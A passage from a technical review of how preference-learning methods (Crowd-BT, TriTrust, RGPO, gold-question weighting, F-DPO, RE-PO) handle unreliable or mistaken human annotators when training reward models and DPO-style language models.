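Chen and colleagues tested the method in a simulation with 100 items of known rank. Ten of 100 simulated annotators labelled each of 400 pairs, and the researchers measured how often the resulting scores put two items in the right order. When annotators were right two thirds of the time on average, this share was 80% with the plain model and 87% with Crowd-BT. When average accuracy was one half, with some good annotators and some bad ones, Crowd-BT raised the share from 54% to 85%. When average accuracy was one third, Crowd-BT did worse than the plain model, at 11% against 17%. Using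 five gold questions to set each annotator's starting reliability raised Crowd-BT's share to 90%.

The gains on real data are much smaller. In the same study, 624 annotators compared the reading difficulty of 491 documents whose grade levels were known. Crowd-BT ordered 69.8% of document pairs correctly, compared with 68.2% for the plain Bradley–Terry model. Taking a majority vote on each pair first gave 66.9%.

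*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on a slightly smaller version of the reading data and found a gain of two points. On about 250,000 judgments of which of two faces was older, Crowd-BT raised accuracy only from 79.01% to 79.17%. The dataset's creators had already removed annotators who failed easy questions, so there was probably little left to correct. When Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers, up to 44% of the pool, the plain model deteriorated sharply, while methods that estimated reliability deteriorated less. Weighting seems most useful as protection against pools with many unreliable annotators.

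Unlike most results on these remedies, these come from comparing the output with established answers. But the methods only ranked a fixed list of items. A reward model has to score responses it has never seen, and none of the tests measured that ability.

### Less influence or a reversed label

The simplest way to use a reliability score is to multiply the loss by it. The loss on a pair becomes −w log σ(u), where w is the weight, and the push on the margin becomes wσ(−u). A positive weight changes the size of the push but not its direction. Putting the reliability η inside the likelihood can reverse the direction. The push is then that of the exact-likelihood loss with a flip rate of 1 − η, which equals η − 0.5 at a margin of zero and is negative whenever η is below one half. The table compares the two methods on a pair where the model is undecided, so the plain loss gives a push of 0.50.

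| Annotator's accuracy | Push when accuracy multiplies the loss | Push when accuracy is inside the likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | −0.30 |

When accuracies are used as multipliers, an annotator who guesses still has more than half as much influence as the best annotator, and one who is usually wrong still pushes the model in the wrong direction. In the example with three annotators, this method gives A a fitted probability of 0.43, so the reward model scores B higher. Crowd-BT with the same accuracies gives A a probability of 0.92.

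Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, argue that filtering out annotators who are consistently wrong wastes information, because their labels become useful when reversed. Their method, TriTrust, models each choice as σ(αu), where α is a trust value that can be negative. In Crowd-BT, an annotator with η at 0.8 still errs about 20% of the time however large the margin is, whereas in TriTrust the error rate of an annotator with positive α approaches zero as the margin grows. Crowd-BT therefore better describes annotators who click carelessly, and TriTrust better describes those who have trouble telling similar responses apart.

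Reversal has a risk that multipliers don't, because the labels alone don't determine which of two opposite solutions is right. In simulations with three reliable annotators and one who preferred the worse option, TriTrust found the correct direction in all 200 runs. It found the wrong direction in all 200 runs when only one annotator was reliable and three preferred the worse option.

TriTrust also depends on the reward model's initial scores. When these were large and random, it succeeded in only 36% of runs, even with three reliable annotators, because it gave early trust to whoever agreed with those scores. Hosseini and colleagues avoid this by starting with equal trust and all scores at zero. They also found that TriTrust reduced the influence of an annotator who reversed only some of her choices, but did not flip her labels. It would probably do the same to a lay annotator who is right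 about most subjects and wrong about antibiotics, since a single trust score can't represent both.

### RGPO

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of these ideas on language model preferences. Its method, reliability-guided preference optimization (RGPO), uses both kinds of correction. RGPO first runs the Dawid–Skene procedure on votes for A, B or a tie to produce a new label for each pair, and drops the pairs whose most probable label is a tie. An annotator's reliability is the average of her probabilities of being right when the true label is A, when it is B and when it is a tie.

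In the second stage, RGPO multiplies each pair's DPO loss by a weight. It sets tie votes aside and adds up the remaining votes in proportion to the annotators' reliability. If P is the resulting share for A, the consistency s and the weight are

s = 1 + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂(1 − P)

weight = ½[tanh(s/λ) + 1]

where λ is a setting, 1 in the main experiments. If four annotators are equally reliable, the weight is 0.88 for a unanimous vote, 0.59 for three against one and 0.50 for an even split. This is a mild adjustment, since an evenly split pair has more than half the weight of a unanimous one. In the three-annotator example the weight is 0.51, because the reliability-weighted vote is nearly tied even though A is 80% likely to be better. RGPO can therefore infer the right label and still give the pair little influence.

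Huang, Zong and colleagues trained on two datasets. MultiPref has 10,461 pairs and 227 annotators, and its experts have a graduate degree in a relevant field, according to *ResponseRank* (2025). The other, a version of HelpSteer2, has individual ratings for 11,824 pairs but doesn't identify the annotators, so the researchers treated each position in a pair's list of ratings as if it were one annotator, which gave them six.

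The experiments added RGPO to DPO and two related methods, SimPO and IPO. SimPO drops the reference model and adjusts for response length, while IPO aims for a fixed margin instead of an ever larger one. The baselines weighted all votes equally. The first win rate in the table is from AlpacaEval 2, which compares 805 answers with those of an older GPT-4 model and adjusts for length. The second is from Arena-Hard, which does the same for 500 difficult prompts but doesn't adjust for length.

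| Data and model | Method | AlpacaEval 2: without RGPO | AlpacaEval 2: with RGPO | Arena-Hard: without RGPO | Arena-Hard: with RGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, Llama 3 8B | DPO | 35.6% | 38.3% | 43.7% | 46.6% |
| | SimPO | 60.5% | 63.3% | 36.1% | 37.6% |
| | IPO | 42.0% | 42.9% | 51.9% | 53.1% |
| MultiPref, Qwen2.5 7B | DPO | 50.8% | 52.0% | 78.2% | 77.1% |
| | SimPO | 73.1% | 80.1% | 82.8% | 85.2% |
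| | IPO | 54.6% | 55.8% | 81.3% | 80.9% |
| HelpSteer2, Llama 3 8B | DPO | 28.8% | 31.8% | 35.0% | 36.7% |
| | SimPO | 28.6% | 40.3% | 6.1% | 26.1% |
| | IPO | 38.7% | 38.8% | 40.0% | 41.8% |
| HelpSteer2, Qwen2.5 7B | DPO | 44.3% | 46.4% | 74.8% | 76.9% |
| | SimPO | 31.0% | 38.5% | 56.7% | 64.9% |
| | IPO | 47.6% | 48.2% | 76.4% | 78.5% |

RGPO raised the AlpacaEval score in all twelve comparisons and the Arena-Hard score in ten. The average AlpacaEval gain was about 1.5 points for DPO and IPO and about 7 for SimPO. Some of the largest gains came where training without RGPO had sharply lowered the model's scores. On HelpSteer2, SimPO alone lowered Llama 3's Arena-Hard score from 36.9% to 6.1%. With RGPO, the score after training was 26.1%, still below the original 36.9%.

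An ablation on MultiPref with Llama 3 and DPO shows which stage helped. It also includes a simpler alternative, which removed every annotation that annotators marked "not confident" or "random guess".

| Version | AlpacaEval 2, unadjusted | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on majority labels | 39.5% | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Loss weights only | 39.0% | 35.8% | 42.5% |
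| Inferred labels only | 40.1% | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Full RGPO | 40.7% | 38.3% | 46.6% |
| DPO with confidence filter | 38.7% | 36.1% | 45.2% |

Most of the gain came from the inferred labels, and the loss weights alone did almost nothing. The inferred labels also change which pairs remain in the data, because they produce more ties and both versions drop ties. The share of ties rose from 12.3% under equal voting to 29.0% under RGPO on MultiPref, and from 11.7% to 31.9% on HelpSteer2. As a result, RGPO trained on about 7,400 MultiPref pairs and the baseline on about 9,200.

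RGPO is thus partly a disagreement filter, and the ablation doesn't separate the effect of dropping pairs from that of correcting labels. Huang, Zong and colleagues also report that RGPO shortened each training epoch by about 19%. This is because its dataset has 19% fewer pairs.

The confidence filter achieved about half of RGPO's gain on Arena-Hard but little of it on AlpacaEval. It also removed far less data, only 1,712 of 41,844 annotations, because annotators called themselves fairly or absolutely confident 96% of the time. A better control would drop as many pairs as RGPO does, choosing those with the closest votes. If that control performed as well as RGPO, estimating annotators' reliability would be unnecessary.

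The results with other weight settings are another reason for caution. Using s itself as the weight gives an evenly split pair no influence and gives a three-to-one pair a fifth of the influence of a unanimous pair. With this harsher weighting, the length-adjusted score fell to 35.5%, the same as for plain DPO. The score was highest, at 39.1%, with λ at 3, where all the weights lie between 0.50 and 0.66. With λ at 2.5, the weights are almost the same, but the score was only 36.4%. That difference is as large as RGPO's gain over DPO. The training settings list a single random seed, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

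None of this shows whether RGPO makes a model more factually accurate. MultiPref includes separate judgments of truthfulness, but Huang, Zong and colleagues used only the helpfulness labels and measured win rates. They also didn't compare RGPO with label smoothing or rDPO, so the study can't show whether using each annotator's identity works better than assuming one flip rate for everyone.

One of the paper's own examples of strong agreement shows how agreement can reward a false answer. In the example, which comes from HelpSteer2, a user asked for an explanation of uniform distributions, and all six ratings favoured a response that used a square with sides of length 1. That response wrongly places the point (0.5, 0.75) at the centre of the square and (0.1, 0.9) in the top right corner. The annotators may reasonably have found it more helpful than the other response, which largely restated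 the definition. But RGPO gives unanimous votes its highest weight, so this preference receives that weight despite the errors in the favoured response.

### Annotators with few labels

MultiPref annotators averaged about 184 annotations each, but the work was unevenly divided. Most reliability scores were between 0.5 and 0.8. Huang, Zong and colleagues attribute the tail below 0.4 mainly to people who had labelled very few pairs. *RE-PO* (2025) also finds a low-reliability tail in MultiPref, but treats it as a group of noisy annotators to down-weight.

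Even if the true labels were known, an accuracy of 70% measured on ten labels would have a margin of error of about 28 points, compared with 7 points for 184 labels. Estimating a confusion matrix takes even more labels. An annotator with 20 labels has seen only about six pairs that RGPO counts as ties, and those six determine a third of the annotator's score. In simulations by Shejole and colleagues, spreading the same number of comparisons over more workers made every method less accurate, and Crowd-BT lost accuracy faster than their method.

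A common remedy is to pull uncertain estimates towards a typical value. *E$^3$mo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for emotion recognition, does this with a Beta prior, which acts like a set of imaginary past labels. Suppose the prior is worth 20 labels, 14 of them correct. An annotator who matches the inferred answer on two of her first five pairs then gets an estimate of (14 + 2)/(20 + 5) = 0.64 instead of 0.40. If she matches on 80 of 200, the estimate is 0.43, because her own record outweighs the prior. According to the benchmark's documentation, such a score is the model's estimate, not an independent measurement of accuracy.

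RGPO's score also depends on how people use the tie option. An annotator who never declares a tie can score at most 0.67, even if they always pick the better response when there is one. The average score on MultiPref was 0.65, so an average score could come from an excellent judge who avoids ties. A developer who cares about factual accuracy would do better to score annotators only on pairs that have a clear winner.

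Huang, Zong and colleagues say their scores allow for the difficulty of an annotator's pairs, but the Dawid–Skene model has no term for difficulty, so an annotator who receives mostly hard medical pairs will tend to look less reliable than an equally good one who receives trivia. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, tested models from educational testing that include such a term. In the simplest one, the probability of a correct label is σ(θ − β), where θ is the annotator's ability and β is the item's difficulty.

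These models inferred labels more consistently than most alternatives on six datasets with known answers. When Wullschleger and colleagues trained classifiers on crowd labels, some methods that model annotators beat a majority vote on F1, a common measure of classification quality. None significantly improved both F1 and calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

### Missing identities

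A developer can't estimate a person's reliability without knowing which labels are theirs. If labels from two people with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.5 appear in random order on each pair, the first and second positions both have an accuracy of 0.7, so there is no reason to give either more weight. In HelpSteer2, though, the six positions had reliability scores from 0.48 to 0.70, and some had consistently higher ratings or larger differences between responses. Huang, Zong and colleagues take this as evidence that position is a useful substitute for identity.

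Another possible explanation is that a position's score reflects the kind of pair rather than the people who rated it. Pairs in HelpSteer2 have different numbers of ratings, so only some pairs have the later positions, and those pairs may be unusual. Keeping an anonymous identifier with every label would avoid this problem with almost no extra work.

Identifiers don't help much if people never judge comparable pairs. Chatbot users, for example, mostly see responses to their own prompts. *Users as Annotators* deals with this by showing users one response from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. If attentive users prefer the stronger model with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η chooses it with probability

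1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

A fully attentive user with μ = 0.6 and a mostly careless user with μ = 1 and η = 0.2 both choose the stronger model 60% of the time, so their choices alone can't distinguish them. The paper suggests estimating μ first, from a few dozen pairs labelled by engineers or language experts. The method also needs a long enough history for each user, and it would misjudge an attentive user who prefers the weaker model's style.

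### Differences of taste

All these methods assume that each pair has one true preference and that departures from it are errors. This assumption is often false for questions of taste. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found real disagreement on 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, after leaving out cases where every annotator was indifferent or had only a slight preference.

Suppose 70% of annotators like short answers, 30% like thorough ones, and everyone is consistent. On pairs that differ only in length, Crowd-BT will estimate a reliability near 1 for the larger group and near 0 for the smaller one. It will then reverse the smaller group's labels, so a preference that 70% of annotators hold appears unanimous. Reversing the labels would be right if the smaller group were always wrong about a factual question, but the formula treats both cases alike.

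Removing noisy labels doesn't solve this either. In *PrefMoE* (2026), an experiment on simulated movement tasks kept the number of preference pairs the same while the pool grew to 100 annotators with increasingly varied preferences. A method for filtering out corrupted labels performed notably worse as the pool grew, because the labels reflected the annotators' real preferences. The paper's own method, which trains several reward models and learns when to rely on each, was much less affected.

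This is also a problem for factual accuracy when a dataset mixes factual and stylistic comparisons. An expert who knows that antibiotics don't cure colds may also prefer longer answers than most crowd workers do. If most of her pairs are about style, her overall reliability estimate will be low, and her medical labels will lose influence along with the rest. A developer could avoid this by estimating reliability separately on factual pairs, but each estimate would then be based on fewer labels.

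## Weighting annotators by their record on questions with known answers

Gold questions compare an annotator's answers with the truth instead of with other annotators' answers. Methods based on agreement need most annotators to be right. Hosseini and colleagues tested this requirement by simulating ten annotators in all 66 possible mixtures of reliable, random and contrary ones. TriTrust found the correct direction in about 99% of runs when reliable annotators outnumbered contrary ones. It did no better than chance when the two groups were equal, and it learned the reverse of the truth when contrary annotators were in the majority. Gold questions avoid this problem because they show whether each annotator tends to be right or wrong, regardless of what the majority believes.

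### One expert against three lay annotators

Suppose three lay annotators choose the amoxicillin answer and a pharmacist chooses the correct one. On gold questions about common illnesses, each lay annotator was right 40% of the time and the pharmacist 90%. If their errors are independent, the probability of these four votes is 0.9 × 0.6³ = 0.194 when the pharmacist is right and 0.1 × 0.4³ = 0.0064 when the lay annotators are right. If both answers were equally likely before the votes, the probability that the pharmacist is right is 0.194/(0.194 + 0.0064), or 0.97.

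Judging the same four people by agreement gives very different results. Suppose 80% of lay annotators believe the false answer on two thirds of the pairs, and 80% choose the true one on the other third. Their real accuracy is then 0.4, but each of them picks the more popular answer 80% of the time. The pharmacist picks it only 37% of the time. With enough labels, the Dawid–Skene procedure would estimate accuracies of about 0.8 for the lay annotators and 0.4 for the pharmacist.

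| Source of the accuracies | Lay accuracy | Weight of each lay vote | Pharmacist's accuracy | Weight of the pharmacist's vote | Probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold questions | 0.4 | −0.41 | 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.97 |
| Agreement | 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.4 | −0.41 | 0.01 |

Weighting annotators by gold questions treats the lay annotators' votes as evidence for the opposite answer, while weighting them by agreement does the same to the pharmacist's vote and so gives the false answer a probability of 0.99.

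Both figures are too high because they are calculated as if the three lay votes were independent evidence. If the lay annotators always voted the same way, their three votes would carry no more information than one. The correct answer's probability would then fall from 0.97 to 0.93 with gold accuracies, and the false answer's from 0.99 to 0.86 with agreement-based ones. The gold figure falls less because most of the evidence comes from the pharmacist, whose vote alone gives a probability of 0.90.

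### From gold questions to weights

A developer first chooses gold questions for each topic where mistakes matter. Writing them is slow, but some datasets already contain suitable material. *FindTheFlaws* contains five datasets covering medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban, an invented language. Experts either confirmed each long solution or marked its errors. Where a question has both a confirmed solution and a flawed one, the developer can use the two as a gold pair. As in the pilot audit, annotators shouldn't know that they are being tested, so the developer mixes the gold pairs, unmarked, into their ordinary work.

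An annotator's estimated accuracy on a topic is the share of its gold questions she answers correctly. If her true accuracy is 0.7, the estimate has a standard error of 0.10 with 20 questions and 0.03 with 200. With 20 questions, two annotators who both have a true accuracy of 0.7 could get estimates of 0.6 and 0.8, each one standard error off. Their weights would then be 0.41 and 1.39, so luck alone would give one more than three times the influence of the other.

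Mistakes in the answer key also distort the weights, especially those of the best annotators. If 5% of the gold answers are wrong, an expert who is right 95% of the time appears to be right 90.5% of the time, and her weight falls from 2.94 to 2.25. For an annotator who is right 60% of the time, the estimate only falls to 59%, so his weight changes little.

The third step is to shrink uncertain estimates towards the average for that topic. The Beta prior described earlier does this, and the spread of accuracies in the pool determines how many imaginary answers it should add. If the average is 0.7 and real accuracies vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.10, the prior should add 0.7 × 0.3/0.10² − 1 = 20 answers, as in the earlier example. The average has to come from the same topic because, on a subject where lay annotators are usually wrong, shrinking towards their overall accuracy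 would make them look more reliable than they are.

Finally, the developer adds up the weights on each pair, converts the total into a probability p that the first response is correct, and trains on

−p log σ(u) − (1 − p) log σ(−u)

This is label smoothing with a separate ε for each pair. The loss is lowest at a margin of log(p/(1 − p)), which equals the total weight of the annotators who chose the first response minus the total weight of those who chose the second. For the panel of four, this margin is 3.41 in favour of the correct answer. The plain loss, given one label for the correct answer and three against, would be lowest at a margin of 1.10 in favour of the false one.

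Most pairs in real datasets have only one label, and for these p is the annotator's accuracy on that topic. When the model scores both responses equally, the gradient on the margin is eight times as large for a label from an annotator with an accuracy of 0.9 as for one from an annotator with an accuracy of 0.55. Gold weights therefore work with one label per pair, but they can't correct that label when an annotator who is usually right gets it wrong.

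A topic can still be too broad. Suppose popular misconceptions make up a fifth of the medical pairs, and lay annotators are right on 20% of those and 85% of the rest. Their overall accuracy on medicine is 72%, which gives each vote a weight of 0.94. Three lay votes then outweigh the pharmacist's, and the formula gives the lay answer a probability of 0.65.

The pharmacist would be right in about 66% of splits against the three lay annotators. The lay annotators are all wrong together far more often than they would be if their errors were independent, because they tend to share the same misconceptions. Dependence between annotators' errors can therefore change which answer wins as well as the confidence assigned to it.

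The developer can detect this with the same gold questions if the lay annotators and the pharmacist all answer them. The developer counts the gold pairs on which the three lay annotators disagree with the pharmacist and checks which side was right. In this example, about 36 of 250 gold pairs would show that split, barely enough to distinguish 66% from 50%. A separate set of gold questions on known misconceptions would give a clearer answer, provided the developer can also recognise misconceptions in the training data.

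### Annotators who score below half

In the panel, three votes for the false answer raise the probability of the correct one from 0.90 to 0.97, because the formula counts a vote from someone who is right 40% of the time as evidence for the other answer. This requires the annotators' accuracy to be below half on the pairs where their votes are reversed, and a low score on gold questions is weaker evidence of that than it looks.

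Part of the problem is that annotators who are usually right can score below half by chance. Someone with an accuracy of 0.6 will get fewer than half of 20 gold questions right about 13% of the time. In a pool of 200 such annotators, a rule that reverses the labels of everyone who scores below half would affect about 25 of them, and their labels would go from 60% correct to 40%. With 200 gold questions each, the chance of scoring below half falls to about 0.2%.

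Adding gold questions doesn't help if they don't represent the training pairs. Developers who worry about shared error will naturally collect misconceptions as gold questions. If misconceptions make up two thirds of the medical gold set, the lay annotators in the last example score 42% on it, even though they are right on 72% of the training pairs. Reversing their medical labels because of that score would reduce the share of correct labels from 72% to 28%.

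Reversing the labels of people who are right slightly less than half the time also gains little. Chowdhury and colleagues estimate that about 25 reversed labels from someone who is right 40% of the time are worth one clean label. For someone who is right 20% of the time, it takes about three. A sensible default is to set negative weights to zero and send the affected pairs to an expert. For the panel, setting negative weights to zero lowers the probability of the correct answer from 0.97 to 0.90. Reversal is worth considering for someone who scores far below half on a gold set that resembles the training pairs, though it would be wise to ask first whether they misread the instructions.

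### Adjusting for what an annotator can judge

Weighting by topic still gives an annotator's labels the same weight on every medical pair, even though the annotator may know that antibiotics don't cure colds but not whether two drugs interact. Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan (2024), in *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, propose modelling annotators' knowledge and judgment explicitly. They observe that reward models often favour length or agreement with the user over factual correctness, and see unreliable annotators as a major reason.

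One method adjusts the Bradley–Terry model for how well an annotator's feedback is expected to match her true preferences. In a test where annotators were likely to give unreliable feedback, it produced preference models that assigned more value to factuality than models from existing methods did.

Discounting hard comparisons could have this effect without reversing any labels, as a small example shows. Every pair has a plain true answer and a confident false one. Annotators can judge a quarter of the pairs, and choose the true answer on 90% of those. They can't judge the rest, where confidence sways them and they choose the true answer only 30% of the time. True answers therefore get 45% of the labels, and a model that learns one trade-off between truth and confidence will score the confident false answer 0.20 higher. If the comparisons that annotators can't judge are left out of the loss,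 the same model will score the true answer 2.20 higher.

The example assumes that the reward model can distinguish true answers from false ones on the hard pairs, even though the annotators can't. If it can't either, it can give factuality more weight without ranking many more pairs correctly. The developer also needs some way to identify the hard comparisons, such as gold questions sorted by difficulty.

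Singhal and colleagues say their approach complements other proposals, such as asking annotators only easy questions or giving them an AI assistant. In the example, collecting only easy pairs would work as well as ignoring the hard ones. But hard pairs can still carry useful information about other qualities, such as clarity, and giving them less weight, rather than none, would keep some of it. Hosseini and colleagues describe a related method, RAPL, which estimates how reliable individual judgments are and uses the estimates to weight reward model training.

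### Whether known answers are better spent on training

Every gold question takes expert time that could be spent labelling training pairs instead. Liu and colleagues raise this objection to expert checks in general. An annotator might produce 1,000 labels a week, and an expert would have to check a few hundred of them to judge her reliably. They point out that a company able to afford this could hire the experts to label the data, though someone would then have to assess the experts.

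The objection is strong when an expert checks each annotator's own labels, because the work grows with the number of annotators. It is weaker for gold questions, since one set of 200 questions can test the whole pool. Clear-cut pairs also need fewer checks. Liu and colleagues found that far fewer checks were enough on the Skywork dataset, where most preferences are clear. A pair with one true and one false answer should be closer to that case.

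The better use depends mainly on how much the annotators differ. The table compares the uses for 20 annotators who have each labelled 1,000 medical pairs. It relies on Chowdhury and colleagues' estimate to convert noisy labels into an equivalent number of clean ones, and assumes independent errors and accurately measured weights.

| Accuracy of the 20 annotators | Value of their labels, equal weights | Value of their labels, gold weights | Added value of 200 expert training labels |
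|---|---|---|---|
| Ten at 0.9, ten at 0.5 | 3,200 | 6,400 | 200 |
| All at 0.7 | 3,200 | 3,200 | 200 |
| All at 0.55 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

In the first pool, 200 gold questions double the value of the lay labels because they identify the ten people who are guessing. In the second, weighting doesn't help and the expert labels help only a little. In the third, everyone is nearly guessing, so there are no reliable annotators to weight more heavily, but 200 expert labels are as informative as all 20,000 lay labels. If all 20 annotators are right only 40% of the time, the model learns the wrong answers from their labels, and the developer needs experts to replace those labels rather than to grade the annotators.

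The table doesn't include the time annotators spend answering gold questions. Asking all 20 annotators to answer 200 gold questions each takes 4,000 judgments, a fifth as many as the training data contains. With 50 questions each, the standard error at an accuracy of 0.7 is 0.06, small enough to distinguish annotators with an accuracy of 0.9 from those at 0.5.

A developer can also use a gold pair twice, first to score the annotators and then to train the reward model on the expert's label. Only the gold pairs reserved for testing the finished reward model need to be excluded from both uses.

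### Reversing pairs with factuality labels

A developer who can get a factuality judgment on every training response doesn't need to score annotators. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, F-DPO, that uses such judgments. It labels each response as factual or hallucinated (containing false or invented claims). If the annotator chose a hallucinated response over a factual one, F-DPO reverses the preference. If both responses have the same label, it keeps the annotator's choice, so people still decide questions of style.

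F-DPO also demands a larger margin when only one response is factual. On those pairs the loss becomes

−log σ(u − βλ)

where β is the usual DPO setting and λ is 100 in the main experiments. This has the same form as the adaptive margin in the *Secrets of RLHF* experiments, but the extra margin comes from factuality labels instead of from other reward models. At a margin of zero, the push on such a pair is close to its maximum of 1 for common values of β, compared with 0.5 under the plain loss, and it fades much later.

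Chaduvula and colleagues started from about 80,000 Skywork preference pairs and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, label the responses. They also had a language model insert two or three subtle errors into correct answers while keeping them fluent and confident. The final dataset had 45,000 pairs. In 20,000, the chosen response was factual and the other was not, in 15,000 both were factual, and in 10,000 neither was.

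The researchers trained seven models on the data. GPT-4o-mini then scored the factuality of each model's answers to held-out prompts on a scale from 0 to 10, and answers scoring below 5 counted as hallucinated. The researchers also tested the two parts of the method separately on five of the models. The table gives the share of hallucinated answers.

| Model | Before training | Plain DPO | Reversal only | Larger margin only | Full F-DPO |
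|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 3.6% | 3.2% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 28.0% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 17.6% | 15.0% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 15.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.4% | 8.8% | 6.8% |

Plain DPO made four of these five models less factual than before training, which fits the idea that the original labels reward some false answers. Compared with plain DPO, reversal alone lowered the rate by an average of about four points, the larger margin alone by seven, and the two together by twelve. The margin-only results for Qwen3 8B and Qwen2 7B are identical on all three published measures, so one set may be a copying error.

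The margin-only version may in effect have dropped the pairs that the full version reversed. When the annotator chose the hallucinated response and the pair has not been swapped, the formula adds βλ to the margin instead of subtracting it, so the wrong label has almost no effect on training. If the code followed the formula, the last two columns compare dropping these pairs with reversing them. Reversing did better on all five models, by about five points on average, though the reversed pairs also received the larger margin.

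GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and graded the answers, which weakens these results because a model could improve its score by learning to match GPT-4o-mini's judgements. Chaduvula and colleagues found a correlation of 0.8 between the judge's scores and human ratings on a sample, so the scores do partly reflect human judgement.

But the factuality scores can also reflect whether an answer is harmful. In one published example, the judge gave a score of 1 to an answer that encouraged breaking into encrypted communications, because it promoted illegal acts, and a 9 to a partial refusal. Some of the improvement may therefore come from more cautious answers.

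A better test is TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, because its reference answers don't come from GPT-4o-mini. On 500 of its questions, Qwen2.5 14B picked the single correct answer 50.0% of the time before training, 47.2% after plain DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO. This is the study's most relevant result, because the benchmark tests false beliefs that people share and the model has to choose between fixed answers. However, the result covers only one model, and two of the benchmark's three multiple-choice measures have the same value as each other for every method, which is odd because they are supposed to differ.

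The benefit was small on ordinary requests. Chaduvula and colleagues ran the factuality judge on the 805 AlpacaEval prompts, where most of the models already hallucinated in only 1–4% of answers. Compared with the untrained models, F-DPO lowered the rate for four of the seven and raised it for three. The rate rose from 1.7% to 3.0% for Qwen3 8B, which had improved most on the held-out prompts, and its average helpfulness score fell from 8.21 to 8.00.

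None of these experiments trained a separate reward model. But F-DPO reverses pairs before training, so a developer could train a reward model on the same corrected pairs. How much this helps depends on the accuracy of the factuality labels. If each response independently gets the right factuality label with probability b, F-DPO corrects a wrong choice with probability b² and reverses a right one with probability (1 − b)². When b is 0.8, the share of pairs in which the true answer is preferred rises from 70% to 86%, or from 30% to 74% with less accurate annotators.

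When b is 0.6, the better annotators' labels do not improve. If the judge shares the annotators' false belief, so that b is 0.2, the share of correct labels in the worse pool falls from 30% to 14%. A developer should therefore measure b on gold questions for each topic, as it does for annotators.

Reducing a long response to one label also causes errors. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mask-DPO* that hallucinated answers usually contain true statements too, so preference learning on whole responses adds noise; their alternative works at a finer level. F-DPO's labelling prompt makes the problem worse, because it counts an answer as hallucinated if it is vague or omits critical facts. A short, correct answer about antibiotics might therefore be labelled as hallucinated. Both responses would then have the same label, and the annotator's choice of amoxicillin would stand.

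## Experiments that compare loss correction with learned weights

A developer can correct the loss using one assumed flip rate or learn during training how much weight to give each label. Most studies can't show which method is better because they compare only one of them with standard training. A few test both on the same data, but they often change something else between runs as well.

### How RE-PO updates its weights

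The closest comparison is in *RE-PO*, published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. Its method gives each annotator a reliability η, as Crowd-BT does, and gives each label a weight w. The weight is the probability that the label reports the true preference, given η and the model's current margin u in favour of the recorded choice:

w = ησ(u) / [ησ(u) + (1 − η)σ(−u)]

This is simpler in log-odds, where the model's margin and the annotator's record just add up:

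log(w/(1 − w)) = u + log(η/(1 − η))

Every η starts at 0.9 in the main experiments. Training then repeats three steps on each batch:

1. Calculate w for every label.
2. Update the model on the loss −w log σ(u) − (1 − w) log σ(−u), with w held fixed.
3. Move each annotator's η a tenth of the way towards the average w of her labels in the batch.

With DPO, this starts out as label smoothing. The model is identical to the reference model at first, so every margin is zero and every w equals η, which is 0.9. The loss is then the cDPO loss with ε = 0.1. Since the average w also equals η, the reliabilities don't change until the margins spread out.

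After that the two methods diverge. With η still at 0.9, RE-PO's weight w rises to 0.99 when the model's margin in favour of the recorded choice is 2. It falls to 0.55 at a margin of −2 and to 0.06 at −5. cDPO uses 0.9 at every margin. At −5, the push towards the recorded choice is therefore 0.89 under cDPO and 0.05 under RE-PO.

The RE-PO push is w − σ(u), the same as that of the exact-likelihood loss with a flip rate of 1 − η. With a single annotator, RE-PO applied to DPO is therefore the exact-likelihood loss, except that it estimates the flip rate during training instead of requiring the developer to set it. The cDPO and rDPO experiments mostly did not test that loss, so RE-PO's results provide some of the missing evidence.

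The paper proves that repeating the update recovers an annotator's true reliability if the model already matches the true preferences. It also tests this with a small Qwen model on copies of UltraFeedback with randomly flipped labels, treating GPT-4o's labels as correct. The estimates followed the true reliabilities closely, even when one of two annotators became steadily noisier.

The condition about the model is the weak point, and the paper acknowledges that a badly misaligned starting model could assign high confidence to wrong labels. If the model scores the incorrect amoxicillin answer two points higher, a lay annotator's label for it gets a weight of 0.99 and the pharmacist's correct label gets 0.55. The pharmacist's estimated reliability then falls, which lowers the weight of her next label.

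### The AlpacaEval 2 results

The main experiment used Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, with prompts from UltraFeedback and responses the models generated themselves. The researchers did not flip any preference labels. They applied smoothing and RE-PO to DPO, IPO, SimPO and CPO, a loss with an extra term that raises the probability of the chosen response. Each cell gives the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate, then the unadjusted one.

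| Model and base loss | Plain | Smoothed | RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, DPO | 28.5% / 28.6% | 29.7% / 27.5% | 35.5% / 33.0% |
| Mistral 7B, IPO | 30.8% / 28.0% | 29.7% / 28.7% | 32.9% / 30.5% |
| Mistral 7B, SimPO | 28.3% / 29.7% | 26.5% / 27.1% | 30.4% / 32.9% |
| Mistral 7B, CPO | 26.3% / 26.4% | 28.5% / 28.8% | 27.6% / 27.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 40.8% / 42.9% | 41.3% / 42.6% | 44.1% / 46.2% |
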